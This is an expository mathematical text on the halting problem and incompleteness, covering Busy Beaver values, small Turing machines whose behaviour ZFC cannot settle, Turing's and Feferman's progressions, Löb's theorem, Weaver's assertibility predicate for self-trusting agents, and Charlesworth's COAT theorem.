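Michel gives another proof that some true non-halting claim is unprovable in S, without using a program that refers to itself. We list all Turing machines as M1, M2, M3 and so on, each starting on a blank tape. We run one step of M1, then two steps each of M1 and M2, then three steps each of M1, M2 and M3, and so on, adding each machine to a first list when it halts. We also go through all the proofs in S, and whenever one ends with "this machine never halts", we add that machine to a second list.

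Suppose S is consistent, so that the second list contains no machine that halts. If S proved every true non-halting claim, every machine would eventually appear in exactly one of the lists. We could then decide whether any machine halts by waiting to see which list it appears in, which the halting theorem rules out. So there is a machine that never halts but that S does not prove never halts.

Very little of this depends on Turing machines. Michel's general theorem applies to any set A of numbers for which a program can list the members, but no program can decide for every number whether it is a member. For a system such as PA or ZFC, there is some number n that is not in A, but the system does not prove this. Logicians usually credit this general form to Stephen Kleene. The proof with two lists does not identify n. For halting, the construction of G does, because it turns a proof checker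 for S into a particular program.

The polynomial equations that have whole-number solutions are another such set. A program can list them all by trying out possible solutions, but no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has one. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed an equation in 2012 that has solutions if and only if a close relative of ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this equation has no solutions.

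### Busy Beaver numbers

Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game in 1962 to give very simple examples of functions that no program can compute. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape. Any such machine that runs for more than BB(n) steps will never halt, so if we knew BB(n), we could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) + 1 steps. A program that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem.

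The same reasoning limits what S can prove. Suppose M is a machine with N states that never halts, but S does not prove this. If S proved BB(N) = L for a particular number L, it could also prove that M is still running after L steps, and therefore that M never halts. So S does not prove the value of BB(N), or even that BB(N) is less than some particular number, because any such upper limit would work just as well. The same is true for every larger number of states, since one can add unused states to M.

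In the other direction, BusyBeaverWiki reports an observation by Oscar Cunningham that a single Busy Beaver value can be enough to prove a system consistent. If an n-state machine halts exactly when a system T is inconsistent, then PA plus the true value of BB(n) as an axiom proves that T is consistent. PA only has to check that the machine does not halt within BB(n) steps.

Mathematicians know the first five Busy Beaver values: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody proved until 2024 that no halting five-state machine runs longer. The Busy Beaver researcher Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which a largely amateur online collaboration wrote in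 Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof by computer.

The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. A computer can run the ones that halt, so the hard part was showing that the others never do. Most methods for this find a set of configurations that includes every configuration the machine reaches. The set must contain no halting configuration, and no step of the machine may lead out of it. A very simple example is the argument that a machine never halts because it only moves between q0 and q1.

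Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude to translate the proof, except the parts for two machines, into another proof assistant, Lean. Proofs for those two followed, the last on 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin.

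Nobody knows the value of BB(6), but it is larger than a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. According to the July bulletin, researchers had still not determined whether 1,064 six-state machines halt, not counting equivalent ones. Blanchard and colleagues believe that deciding whether some six-state machines halt is mathematically hard.

### Small machines that set theory cannot settle

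The contradiction search works for ZFC as it does for PA: if ZFC is consistent, the search runs forever and ZFC does not prove this. If ZFC is also sound for halting claims, it does not prove the opposite either. Since 2016 researchers have competed to build small machines whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. BusyBeaverWiki keeps a history of the records, based partly on the discoverers' own reports. These are some of them:

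| States | Date | Discoverer | Formal proof listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | none |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
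| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

Yedidia and Aaronson's machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by Harvey Friedman, rather than searching directly for a contradiction. Friedman has not published a full proof that ZFC cannot prove the statement. As far as the Busy Beaver researcher House knows, all the later machines, up to the 432-state record, derive from O'Rear's and test for a contradiction.

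These machines actually search in a weaker system, which leaves out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity. (Regularity rules out, for example, sets that are members of themselves.) House explains that this makes no difference because mathematicians can translate any ZFC proof into a proof in the weaker system about a restricted class of sets. A contradiction in ZFC would become a contradiction in the weaker system, so if either system is inconsistent, both are.

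Ligocki thought the 432-state result was about as believable as the 745-state one, but warned that all of the results could contain small bugs, because the programming is very technical and he knew of no formal verification. Blanchard and colleagues listed the 432-state machine as awaiting verification. The three most recent records have stronger support, since the wiki links to a Rocq file for each. Rocq can check that the proof is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one and that the file describes the axioms of set theory and the machine correctly. The wiki lists no independent reviewer who has done this for the 215-state machine.

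If the result is right, ZFC cannot settle the behaviour of a machine described by a table with at most 430 entries, and it does not prove the value of BB(215). PA also cannot prove that this machine never halts, because ZFC proves everything about numbers that PA does. The wiki also lists a 372-state machine that House built for PA in February 2026. It uses simpler axioms that are still strong enough to reproduce PA, but the newer set theory machines are smaller.

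The smallest n for which ZFC fails to prove the value of BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. The lower limit comes from the five-state proof, which, according to BusyBeaverWiki, uses only techniques that one could carry out in set theory. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC fails to prove the value of BB(20) and that PA fails to prove the value of BB(10).

The upper limit depends on how compactly people can program a search, so it may fall a good deal further. The machines for Goldbach's conjecture show how large such reductions can be. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, announced one by Yedidia with 4,888 states, and Blanchard and colleagues cite one with 25, whose construction has a formal proof in Lean. Proving the value of BB(25) would settle Goldbach's conjecture, at least in principle, because the 25-state machine either halts within that many steps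 or never halts. Raising the lower limit is much harder, because proving the value of BB(6) requires settling whether each six-state machine halts, including machines that may involve difficult unsolved problems.

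## Adding axioms and trusting another prover

The simplest response to an unprovable truth is to add it to the system as an axiom. If S is consistent, S plus the axiom "S is consistent" proves that no search for a contradiction in S halts. Let G be a program that searches for an S-proof that G never halts. PA proves that G runs forever if and only if S is consistent, so the extended system also proves that G runs forever. The new axiom doesn't add any true claims that a program halts, since S already proves them all.

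But the larger system has its own program G and does not prove that this G never halts, so we can repeat the step. Let stage 0 be S, and let each later stage be the previous stage plus the axiom that the previous stage is consistent. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that if S is sound for halting claims, every stage is strictly stronger than the one before it. Soundness for halting claims carries over from stage to stage. Suppose S together with the true axiom "Q never halts" proves that P halts. Then S alone proves that Q halts or P halts, which is a halting claim about a program that runs the two side by side until one halts. Since S is sound for halting claims, at least one of them halts, and since Q never halts, P must.

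Stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages. It proves that each finite stage is consistent, but not that stage ω itself is. Stage ω+1 therefore adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent, stage ω+2 does the same for stage ω+1, and so on through larger and larger ordinals. Aaronson writes in *What Alan T. did for his PhD* that for every stage, there is a machine that runs forever, but only later stages prove that it does.

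The definition first runs into a problem at stage ω+1, which adds the axiom "stage ω is consistent". This axiom must be a sentence of arithmetic, so it must refer to stage ω through a program that lists stage ω's axioms. Many programs list the same axioms, and PA may be unable to prove that two of them do. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that the definition therefore does not determine stage ω+1 until we choose a program. An ordinal notation is a code number that records such choices.

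### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing (1938) studied these sequences in his Princeton thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939. In modern terms, he proved that for every true non-halting claim, there is a notation for ω+1 such that the sequence starting from PA proves the claim at stage ω+1.

For any program P, we can write a program L that supplies the systems to combine at stage ω. For each n, L runs P for n steps. If P has not halted by then, L supplies stage n. If P has halted, L supplies stage ω+1, which is itself defined using L. The recursion theorem allows L to refer to itself.

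1. Suppose P halts. Then L supplies stage ω+1 at some point, so stage ω contains everything in stage ω+1.
2. One of the axioms of stage ω+1 is "stage ω is consistent". So stage ω proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if stage ω is consistent, P never halts. PA can carry out this argument.
4. Stage ω+1 contains PA and the axiom "stage ω is consistent", so it proves that P never halts.

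If P never halts, L supplies only the finite stages, and the notation is genuine. If P halts, the notation stands for no ordinal, and the "stage" it describes is inconsistent.

This argument doesn't use the consistency axioms of the finite stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that the same method works without ordinals. A program can list the axioms of PA while running P, and add 0 = 1 to the list if P halts. If P never halts, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. But PA plus "the axioms this program lists are consistent" proves that P never halts, because otherwise 0 = 1 would be on the list.

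Suppose somebody wants to use this theorem to prove Goldbach's conjecture. They take P to be the search for a counterexample, and if the conjecture is true, the corresponding stage ω+1 proves it. But the only apparent reason to accept that stage's axioms is that the notation is genuine, which is the case exactly if the search never halts. Turing said the theorem was "of no value", because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem would be assuming Fermat's Last Theorem when they accepted the notation. He had been thinking of large ordinals with simple notations, but the theorem's proof used a small ordinal with a very artificial notation.

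Turing hoped to confine all the non-mechanical steps in mathematics to one kind, checking that notations are genuine. No program can do this checking. If one could, a program could list everything that the genuine stages prove, which would give a consistent, checkable system that proves every true non-halting claim. The first incompleteness theorem rules out such a system. For the same reason, no single notation works for all true non-halting claims, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) observe in *Feferman's completeness theorem*.

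We could try to exclude the trick by requiring that what a stage proves depend only on the ordinal, not its notation. Turing showed that no system that meets this requirement can be complete. Roughly, suppose some statement B becomes provable at a certain infinite stage, whatever notation we use, and at no earlier one. Given any machine, Turing constructs a notation that stands for that stage if the machine never halts and for an earlier one if it does. Searching for proofs of B using these notations would then list the machines that never halt, which would let us solve the halting problem. This also undermines an idea that Turing found attractive, measuring the depth of a theorem by the smallest ordinal that suffices to prove it. Walsh reports that these measurements seem to work for the notations that mathematicians naturally use, but nobody has a precise definition of "natural".

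### Feferman's extension to all arithmetical truths

The axiom that S is consistent excludes only a proof of 0 = 1. Reflection axioms express more trust in S, and logicians distinguish two kinds:

- Local reflection has the axiom "if S proves A, then A" for each sentence A.
- Uniform reflection has the axiom "for every number n, if S proves A(n), then A(n)" for each property A that the language can express.

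Consistency is the case of local reflection where A is 0 = 1. Adding uniform reflection for PA to PA's axioms would make it possible to derive from Artemov's theorem the single sentence stating PA's consistency.

Turing's progression used a restricted form of local reflection. He expected it to prove every true statement of the same form as the twin prime conjecture, "for every number there is another such that …", but could show this only for non-halting claims. Solomon Feferman later refuted this expectation. Local reflection adds axioms of the form "if stage b proves A, then A". If stage b does prove A, the axiom adds nothing. If it does not, a search for a proof of A never halts, and the axiom follows from this true non-halting claim. So local reflection, however often one repeats it, proves only what already follows from PA plus all true non-halting claims, and some true statements of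 the twin prime form do not follow from these.

This argument fails for uniform reflection, because one axiom covers infinitely many sentences. Feferman proved in 1962 that if one starts from PA and adds uniform reflection at each stage, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

His proof is notoriously hard. Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler one that also shows more clearly where the information comes from. Given a sentence A, they construct a tree of finite attempts to refute A, where an attempt ends as soon as it fails. A is true exactly if no branch goes on forever. They then arrange the points of the tree in a line, with each point after all of its extensions, so that an endless branch becomes an endless descent. A computer can compare any two points in this order. But the order has no endless descent, and so represents an ordinal, exactly if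 A is true. Repeating uniform reflection along the order, and then once more, gives a system that proves induction along the order and, from that, proves A.

They also determine how far one has to go. If we allow any computable order that PA recognises as an order, ω+1 is enough for every true statement of the form "for every … there is … such that for every …". Stopping at ω leaves some true statements unproved, even among those of the twin prime form. Turing's and Feferman's notations are more restrictive and can require longer orders. In either version, recognising that the order is genuine is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true, so Feferman's theorem gives an agent no method for finding out whether a sentence is true.

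### What happens if an axiom is false

If the starting axioms are true and the notation is genuine, every stage is sound. A false starting axiom can make later stages inconsistent, and how soon depends on the axiom. PA\*, which is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", becomes inconsistent at the first step because it already proves its own inconsistency.

Other errors last longer. If ZFC is consistent, an agent could start with PA plus the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", add consistency axioms one at a time, and never reach a contradiction. Every finite stage is consistent because ZFC plus the same false axiom is consistent and proves that every finite stage is true of the natural numbers. Yet every stage also proves the false claim that the contradiction search for ZFC halts.

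Turing's construction can expose this error. Let P be the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. P never halts, so the notation built from it is genuine, and stage ω+1 along that notation proves that P never halts. But the starting system proves that P halts, so stage ω+1 is inconsistent. The same argument works for any starting system that proves a false halting claim. Repeatedly adding consistency axioms is therefore safe along every genuine notation if and only if the starting system is sound for halting claims.

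Uniform reflection requires more of the starting system than consistency axioms do. If PA is sound, then PA plus "PA proves some false halting claim" is sound for halting claims, so it stays consistent however many consistency axioms are added. But one step of uniform reflection adds "for every program P, if this system proves that P halts, then P halts". Because the system includes PA, it now proves that every halting claim PA proves is true, which contradicts its extra axiom.

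### Löb's theorem

Each of these steps produces a system that justifies trust in an earlier system but not in itself. An agent that reasons in a sound system S might want S to prove "if S proves A, then A" for every sentence A, since all of these statements are true. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, S proves such a statement only when it also proves A.

Pakhomov and colleagues note that the theorem is really Gödel's second theorem for the system S plus "not A". Call that system U.

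1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. U contains S and proves "not A", so U proves that S does not prove A.
3. If U were inconsistent, S would prove A, because "not A" would lead to a contradiction in S. PA can prove this fact, so U proves that U is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent. So S proves A.

If A is 0 = 1, the theorem says that S proves its own consistency only if S is inconsistent.

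A program H, which resembles G, searches for an S-proof of "H halts" and halts if it finds one. Löb's theorem implies that H halts, which is odd because it seems that H could also run forever without contradiction. From the way H works, S proves "if S proves that H halts, then H halts". By the theorem, S then proves that H halts, so H finds a proof and halts.

### Weaver's two machines

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver uses two machines to show how Löb's theorem limits a reasoner that has to act. A machine M reasons in S and may perform a certain action once it has established a sentence A. M builds an assistant, M′, that also reasons in S and sends a signal when it has proved A. M has established that M′ works correctly.

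When M′ signals that it has found a proof of A, M can conclude that S proves A. M cannot conclude A itself without "if S proves A, then A", which S proves only if S already proves A. M therefore can't count on having this implication until it has a proof of A, and by then it doesn't need M′. So M has to fetch the proof from M′ and check every line, although it has already established that the proof is correct. In Muehlhauser's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver gives the example of someone who wants to be sure that a spaceship will not blow up. Even after a reliable program reports that it has found a proof, this person still has to check the proof by hand, which may be impossible if it is astronomically long.

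There is an easy repair for this case. We can change the rule for acting so that "S proves A" permits whatever A permits. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because M still never infers A. But Weaver shows that the repair is too narrow:

- M may prove "A, or S proves A" without proving either part. For example, M might show that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that S proves the ship safe if the hypothesis is false.
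- M may prove that, for every n, S proves A(n), without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. This happens when A(n) is "n does not code an S-proof of 0 = 1", for the same reason that Artemov's trivial selector always succeeds.

Ignoring every mention of provability would permit too many inferences. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's second theorem. Removing both references to proof gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

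### Assertibility

Weaver's solution is to add a new predicate to the language, which applies to the code numbers of sentences and means that a sentence is assertible. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. His main axioms are:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly if A is assertible or B is, and similarly for "and".
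- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly if A(n) is assertible for every n.
- If "if A, then B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.

Under a further axiom, all the ordinary axioms of the system are assertible. S⁺ is S with these additions. S⁺ proves, by induction on the lines of a proof, that everything provable in S⁺ is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

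This does not conflict with Löb's theorem because Weaver leaves out the principle "if A is assertible, then A". Accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that use the principle itself. It would also bring back a version of the liar paradox. Let L be the statement that L is not assertible. If L holds, then L is assertible by the first axiom and not assertible by definition, so L is false. With the missing principle, L would be true if it were assertible, so we could infer that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would also be true. Weaver also has to give up the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, because it too would lead to an assertible contradiction.

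The machines now follow the rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". When M′ reports a proof of A, M concludes that A is assertible and acts. If M has proved "A, or S⁺ proves A", then A is assertible in either case. If S⁺ proves A(n) for every n, then each A(n) is assertible, and so is "for every n, A(n)".

Here too, the guarantee depends on the starting axioms. Weaver proves that if S is sound, S⁺ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, but it is not enough for S to be consistent. If S is PA\*, then S⁺ proves that a PA-proof of 0 = 1 exists. Any PA-proof is also a proof in S⁺, so S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so S⁺ proves that every sentence is assertible, and a machine that reasons this way could justify any action. S⁺ is still consistent if PA is, so checking for contradictions would not reveal the problem.

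Assertibility also does not solve the problem that prompted Weaver's paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had asked when an agent can approve a successor that will act on its own. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their 2013 paper, calls the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Here M has to approve all the successor's future decisions before there is any particular proof to report. One solution is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. Another is to give it a stricter rule. If M accepts a sentence with nine layers of "it is assertible that" in front, it can approve a successor that accepts only eight, because whatever the successor proves is assertible. The successor can then approve one that accepts seven, but the layers eventually run out.

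To continue the chain forever, Weaver starts with an infinite "nonstandard" number of layers, which is larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on but can still be reduced by 1 again and again. All the machines in the chain are then equally strong. He admits that this solution is unusual and suspects that the problem as posed has no ordinary one. If an agent can freely hand its goal to an exact copy, the copy may also hand it on, so that the work never gets done. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver said he felt that the description of the problem was missing something essential. More recent work has partly moved away from proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, since Löb's theorem does not block probabilistic reasoning in the same way.

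### A reasoner with every true non-halting claim

Trust is easier when the two reasoners use different systems and one system proves the other sound. A model from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, uses this to let agents predict one another. One reasoner works in PA plus all true non-halting claims (PA-plus). The other works in ZFC, which has much stronger general principles but lacks some of those claims.

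PA-plus is also what all of Turing's genuine stages prove together. No program can list its axioms, but a program could recognise them with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Neither reasoner is simulable, because finding out whether ZFC proves a sentence takes a halting oracle, and finding out whether PA-plus does takes a more powerful one, which determines whether programs with a halting oracle halt.

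Let C be any combination of halting and non-halting claims using "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that PA-plus proves C if C is true and doesn't if C is false. If C is true, PA proves the true halting claims needed to prove C, and PA-plus has the true non-halting claims as axioms. If C is false, PA-plus can't prove it because PA-plus is sound. ZFC can prove this soundness because it can show that PA's axioms hold for the natural numbers and that the extra axioms are true by definition.

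The model applies this to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it proves that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. An open box holds $1,000, and the agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. As in the tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic*, the agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action for which it can prove "if I do this, I get that payoff". We assume that ZFC is sound.

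Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA-plus. The agent's choice depends only on what ZFC proves, so a statement about that choice is a combination of halting and non-halting claims. ZFC therefore proves that the predictor is right, even if it cannot determine the prediction. The agent finds no proof that an action would earn $1,001,000, because it would then take that action, and a correct predictor would make the proven statement false. The agent proves that taking one box earns $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

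Suppose instead that the agent uses PA-plus and the predictor uses ZFC. The predictor's decision depends only on what ZFC proves, so the agent can prove whether the closed box is full. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both. The predictor cannot follow every step of the agent's reasoning, but ZFC proves that PA-plus gives the right answer about the box. ZFC therefore proves that the agent will take both boxes whether the closed one is full or empty. The predictor leaves it empty, and the agent gets only $1,000, which is $999,000 less than the agent that could only trust the prediction got.

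## Constructing a halting question that a fallible agent cannot settle

The argument that program G never halts works only for a consistent proof system. An inconsistent system proves every statement, but people and ordinary software can contradict themselves without asserting everything. For example, someone who calls 91 prime and denies it years later does not go on to assert that 0 = 1. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, proves a result about halting questions that applies to reasoners who contradict themselves, even if most of their answers are wrong.

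### An agent is a function on numbers

In Charlesworth's model, an agent is any function from a set of natural numbers to the natural numbers. Each input is the code of a question, and the output is the code of the agent's answer. If the function has no value for an input, the agent never answers that question.

Charlesworth gets such a function from a person, a computer or a group of both by giving the agent a coded question n. The agent receives no further input until it has responded with n followed by a number that codes its answer, because another input might happen to contain the solution. The function records only the agent's first answer, even if the agent later changes its mind. The model ignores any output that is not in the required form.

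An agent can therefore misread questions, respond with nonsense and contradict itself. It can even give opposite answers about the same Turing machine. A machine has many codes because its states can be numbered in different orders. For example, swapping the names q1 and q2 throughout a machine's table changes its code but not what it does. The two codes are different inputs, so a function can have different values for them. If a machine has a hundred codes, an agent might answer correctly for one and wrongly for the other ninety-nine.

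A function's wrong value on one input doesn't restrict its values on other inputs. So, unlike a proof system, an agent that contradicts itself about one program can still be right about many others.

### Why the obvious theorem fails

Suppose we give the agent one claim at a time, such as "P halts" or "P never halts", and ask whether it is true. The natural counterpart of the incompleteness theorem would be that every simulable agent fails to accept some true claim of this kind. One might try to prove it as follows:

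1. Suppose a program M simulates the agent, and the agent accepts every true halting claim and every true non-halting claim.
2. Given any program P, ask M about "P halts" and, separately, about "P never halts".
3. One of these claims is true, so M accepts it.
4. Report the claim that M accepts. This solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

The last step fails if M accepts both claims. An agent that answers "true" to every question accepts every true claim, and a very short program simulates it, so the proposed theorem is false. The attempt succeeds for agents that never accept both a claim and its negation, but Charlesworth wants to avoid assuming this consistency. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) describes this as an impasse serious enough to consider giving up the search for such a theorem.

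We could instead require the agent to answer "true" or "false" correctly for every halting claim. The always-true agent fails this test because it wrongly accepts "P halts" for programs that run forever. But it also accepts the true claim "P never halts" when asked, so it has not missed that truth. Charlesworth wanted a particular truth that the agent fails to recognise, as in Gödel's theorem.

### Two-choice halting questions

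Charlesworth's solution is to put two claims about a coded program, that it halts and that it doesn't, into a single input and ask the agent to choose between them. The agent settles this two-choice halting question if it chooses the true claim. Exactly one of the claims is true, so an agent that chooses the false one fails to settle the question. The agent that always answers "true" no longer succeeds, because "true" is not one of the choices and counts as no answer in the model.

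The halting question (m, x) is whether the machine with code m halts when it starts with the number x on its tape. A single number, such as 2ᵐ × 3ˣ, can code the pair. The answer is a list, also coded as a number, whose last item is the code of either the halting claim or the non-halting claim. The earlier items may be an attempted proof, but the agent can leave them out. I shorten the two possible answers to "halts" and "does not halt".

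Each of Charlesworth's questions contains only a machine's code, and the question is whether the machine halts when its starting tape holds that same question. This covers every program, because a machine can begin by erasing its tape and writing something else. The choice of code for a machine can affect which claim is true, although Charlesworth says it does not. The code is part of the starting tape, and a machine might halt only if that code is even. The theorem still holds because it always concerns one specific code. Keeping the machine and the tape separate, as in (m, x), avoids the complication.

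### The COAT theorem

For every agent, at least one of the following is true:

- No program simulates the agent.
- There is a two-choice halting question that the agent does not settle.

Charlesworth calls this the COAT theorem, for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth". Computationalism is the view that a computer program could reproduce the workings of a mind, and "absolute" is Gödel's word for truths that hold without any further hypothesis. The theorem is modelled on Gödel's disjunction about minds and machines.

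The proof repeats the earlier failed argument, this time using two-choice halting questions. Suppose a program M simulates the agent, and the agent settles every two-choice halting question. Given any machine m and any input x, we could form the question (m, x), run M on it and report the last item of the answer. M would always answer, because the agent does, and the answer would always be true. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the supposition is false.

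The two alternatives can hold separately or together:

- An agent that always answers "halts" is simulable, and it fails to settle every question about a program that runs forever.
- The function that gives the true answer to every two-choice halting question is also an agent, and it settles them all. By the theorem, no program simulates it.
- If we change one answer of that perfect function, it fails to settle one question. It is still not simulable, because with a program that simulated it we could correct the one wrong answer and solve the halting problem.

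Most agents in this sense are not simulable, because we can list all programs, but no list contains every function from numbers to numbers.

The theorem also allows an agent to do better when we ask the question differently. As Charlesworth points out in both articles, an agent that fails to choose the true claim from a pair may still answer "true" when given that claim alone. The always-true agent gives that answer to every claim.

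### The diagonal program

The proof above shows that an unsettled question exists but does not identify one. The COAT theorem has a second part that does: a program can turn the code of any simulator M into a specific question that the simulated agent fails to settle. As with G, the method is to write a machine that uses whatever number is on its tape. Call the machine E. When it starts on a number m, it does the following:

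1. It forms the question (m, m).
2. It runs M on this question.
3. If M answers "halts", E enters a loop that has no exit.
4. If M answers "does not halt", E halts.
5. If M stops with an output that is not an answer, E enters the loop.

E has a code, e. The diagonal program D is E started on e. The question about D is (e, e), and this is the question that E forms and passes to M. So D simulates the agent's answer about D and then does the opposite. There are three cases:

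- The agent answers "halts". D enters the loop and never halts, so the answer is wrong.
- The agent answers "does not halt". D halts, so the answer is wrong.
- The agent never answers. D either simulates it forever or, after a badly formed output, enters the loop. So "D never halts" is true, and the agent has not given this answer.

Whatever the agent does, it fails to settle (e, e). Charlesworth proves this as a lemma and contrasts it with the usual proof of the halting theorem, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that some machine answers every halting question correctly. In the lemma, M exists and there is no contradiction, and Charlesworth does not assume that even 1% of M's answers are right.

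Charlesworth also presents the construction as a computer program in a game called CHESS, for "CHEcking the Stopping of Software". Each player is given the text of a program and must decide without outside help whether it halts. If a player is itself software, we can turn it into a function called Check, which returns "true" if the player decides that a program halts, returns "false" if the player decides that it does not, and runs forever if the player makes no decision. The program CheckMate calls Check on its own text. If Check returns "true", CheckMate enters an endless loop, and if Check returns "false", CheckMate halts. The software player therefore cannot decide correctly whether CheckMate halts, although another player might.

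It matters that agents can stay silent, because an agent can avoid a wrong answer about its diagonal program only by never answering. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) starts from a similar fact about functions. The computable functions can be listed as f0, f1, f2 and so on, so that a single program computes fi(x) from i and x, if the list includes functions that lack values for some inputs. No such list contains exactly the computable functions that have a value for every input. If one did, the function g(x) = fx(x) + 1 would also be computable and have a value for every input, but it would differ from each fi at input i. If functions may lack values, g is on the list, say as fj. Then fj(j) would have to equal fj(j) + 1, so fj has no value at j, which corresponds to the agent never answering.

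### Recognising the question does not help

An agent can recognise the question about its own diagonal program, but this does not help it answer correctly. By the recursion theorem, a program can use its own code, so the agent can construct e and check whether it is being asked about (e, e). But D simulates the whole agent, including this check. The agent's designer can only choose whether it answers wrongly or gives no answer.

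Somebody else can correct the mistake afterwards. Take an agent that always answers "halts", and add an exception so that it answers "does not halt" to (e, e). The altered agent is right about D, because D still simulates the original agent. But simulating the altered agent gives a different diagonal program, and the altered agent wrongly answers "halts" about that one. Adding an exception for that program leads to a third, and so on, much as adding one unprovable truth to a proof system as an axiom leaves others unproved.

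Even without an exception, an agent can be right about D's behaviour under another code. Renaming the states of E gives a machine that behaves the same way but has a different code, e′. When started on e, this machine also passes the question (e, e) to M, so it halts if and only if D does. An agent that wrongly answers "halts" to (e, e) can still correctly answer "does not halt" to (e′, e). The theorem therefore has to specify the code as well as the program.

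### Four agents and their diagonal programs

The simplest agent always answers "halts". Its diagonal program, D, runs the simulator, gets the answer "halts" and enters the loop. The agent is wrong, but nobody can show this just by running D, because after any number of steps D might halt later. One has to look at D's table and see that the loop has no exit.

The second agent runs the given program for 1,000 steps. If the program has halted by then, the agent answers "halts"; otherwise, it answers "does not halt". A program can always determine whether a machine stops within a fixed number of steps, and *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* gives a few lines of code that do this for a limit of ten steps. The agent's "halts" answers are all correct, but it wrongly answers "does not halt" for programs that halt after more than 1,000 steps.

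To answer the question about its own D, this agent runs D for 1,000 steps. D in turn simulates the agent, which runs D, but the agent still finishes because it stops after 1,000 steps however far D has got. If D halted within those steps, the agent would answer "halts", and D would then enter the loop and never halt, which is a contradiction. So D is still running after 1,000 steps, and the agent answers "does not halt". D eventually finishes simulating this answer and halts. In this case, running D for long enough shows that the agent was wrong.

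An agent with a high enough limit would see this D halt and answer correctly. But that agent has its own diagonal program, which halts only after the higher limit.

The other two agents look for proofs. The PA searcher goes through all PA proofs in the order of their codes until it finds one that proves either the halting claim or the non-halting claim in the question, then gives that claim as its answer. The PA\* searcher does the same with proofs in PA\*, the system that adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA.

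For these agents, D searches for a proof of "D halts" or "D never halts". It loops if it first finds a proof of "D halts", and halts if it first finds a proof of "D never halts". This is the program R from Rosser's method, which Amit Sahai also describes in a comment under the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. A consistent system that contains PA proves neither claim about its own R. So if the agent's system is consistent, D searches forever and the agent never answers, although "D never halts" is true.

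PA\* is consistent if PA is, so assuming that PA is consistent is enough to show that neither searcher ever answers. If PA were inconsistent, each searcher would find a proof of one claim or the other and answer, and D would then do the opposite, making the answer wrong. The searchers therefore fail whether or not PA is consistent, and we need consistency only to conclude that they never answer.

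| Agent | Its answer about its own D | What D does |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "halts" | "halts" | loops forever |
| Runs the program for 1,000 steps | "does not halt" | halts after more than 1,000 steps |
| Searches for PA proofs, if PA is consistent | none | searches forever |
| Searches for PA\* proofs, if PA is consistent | none | searches forever |

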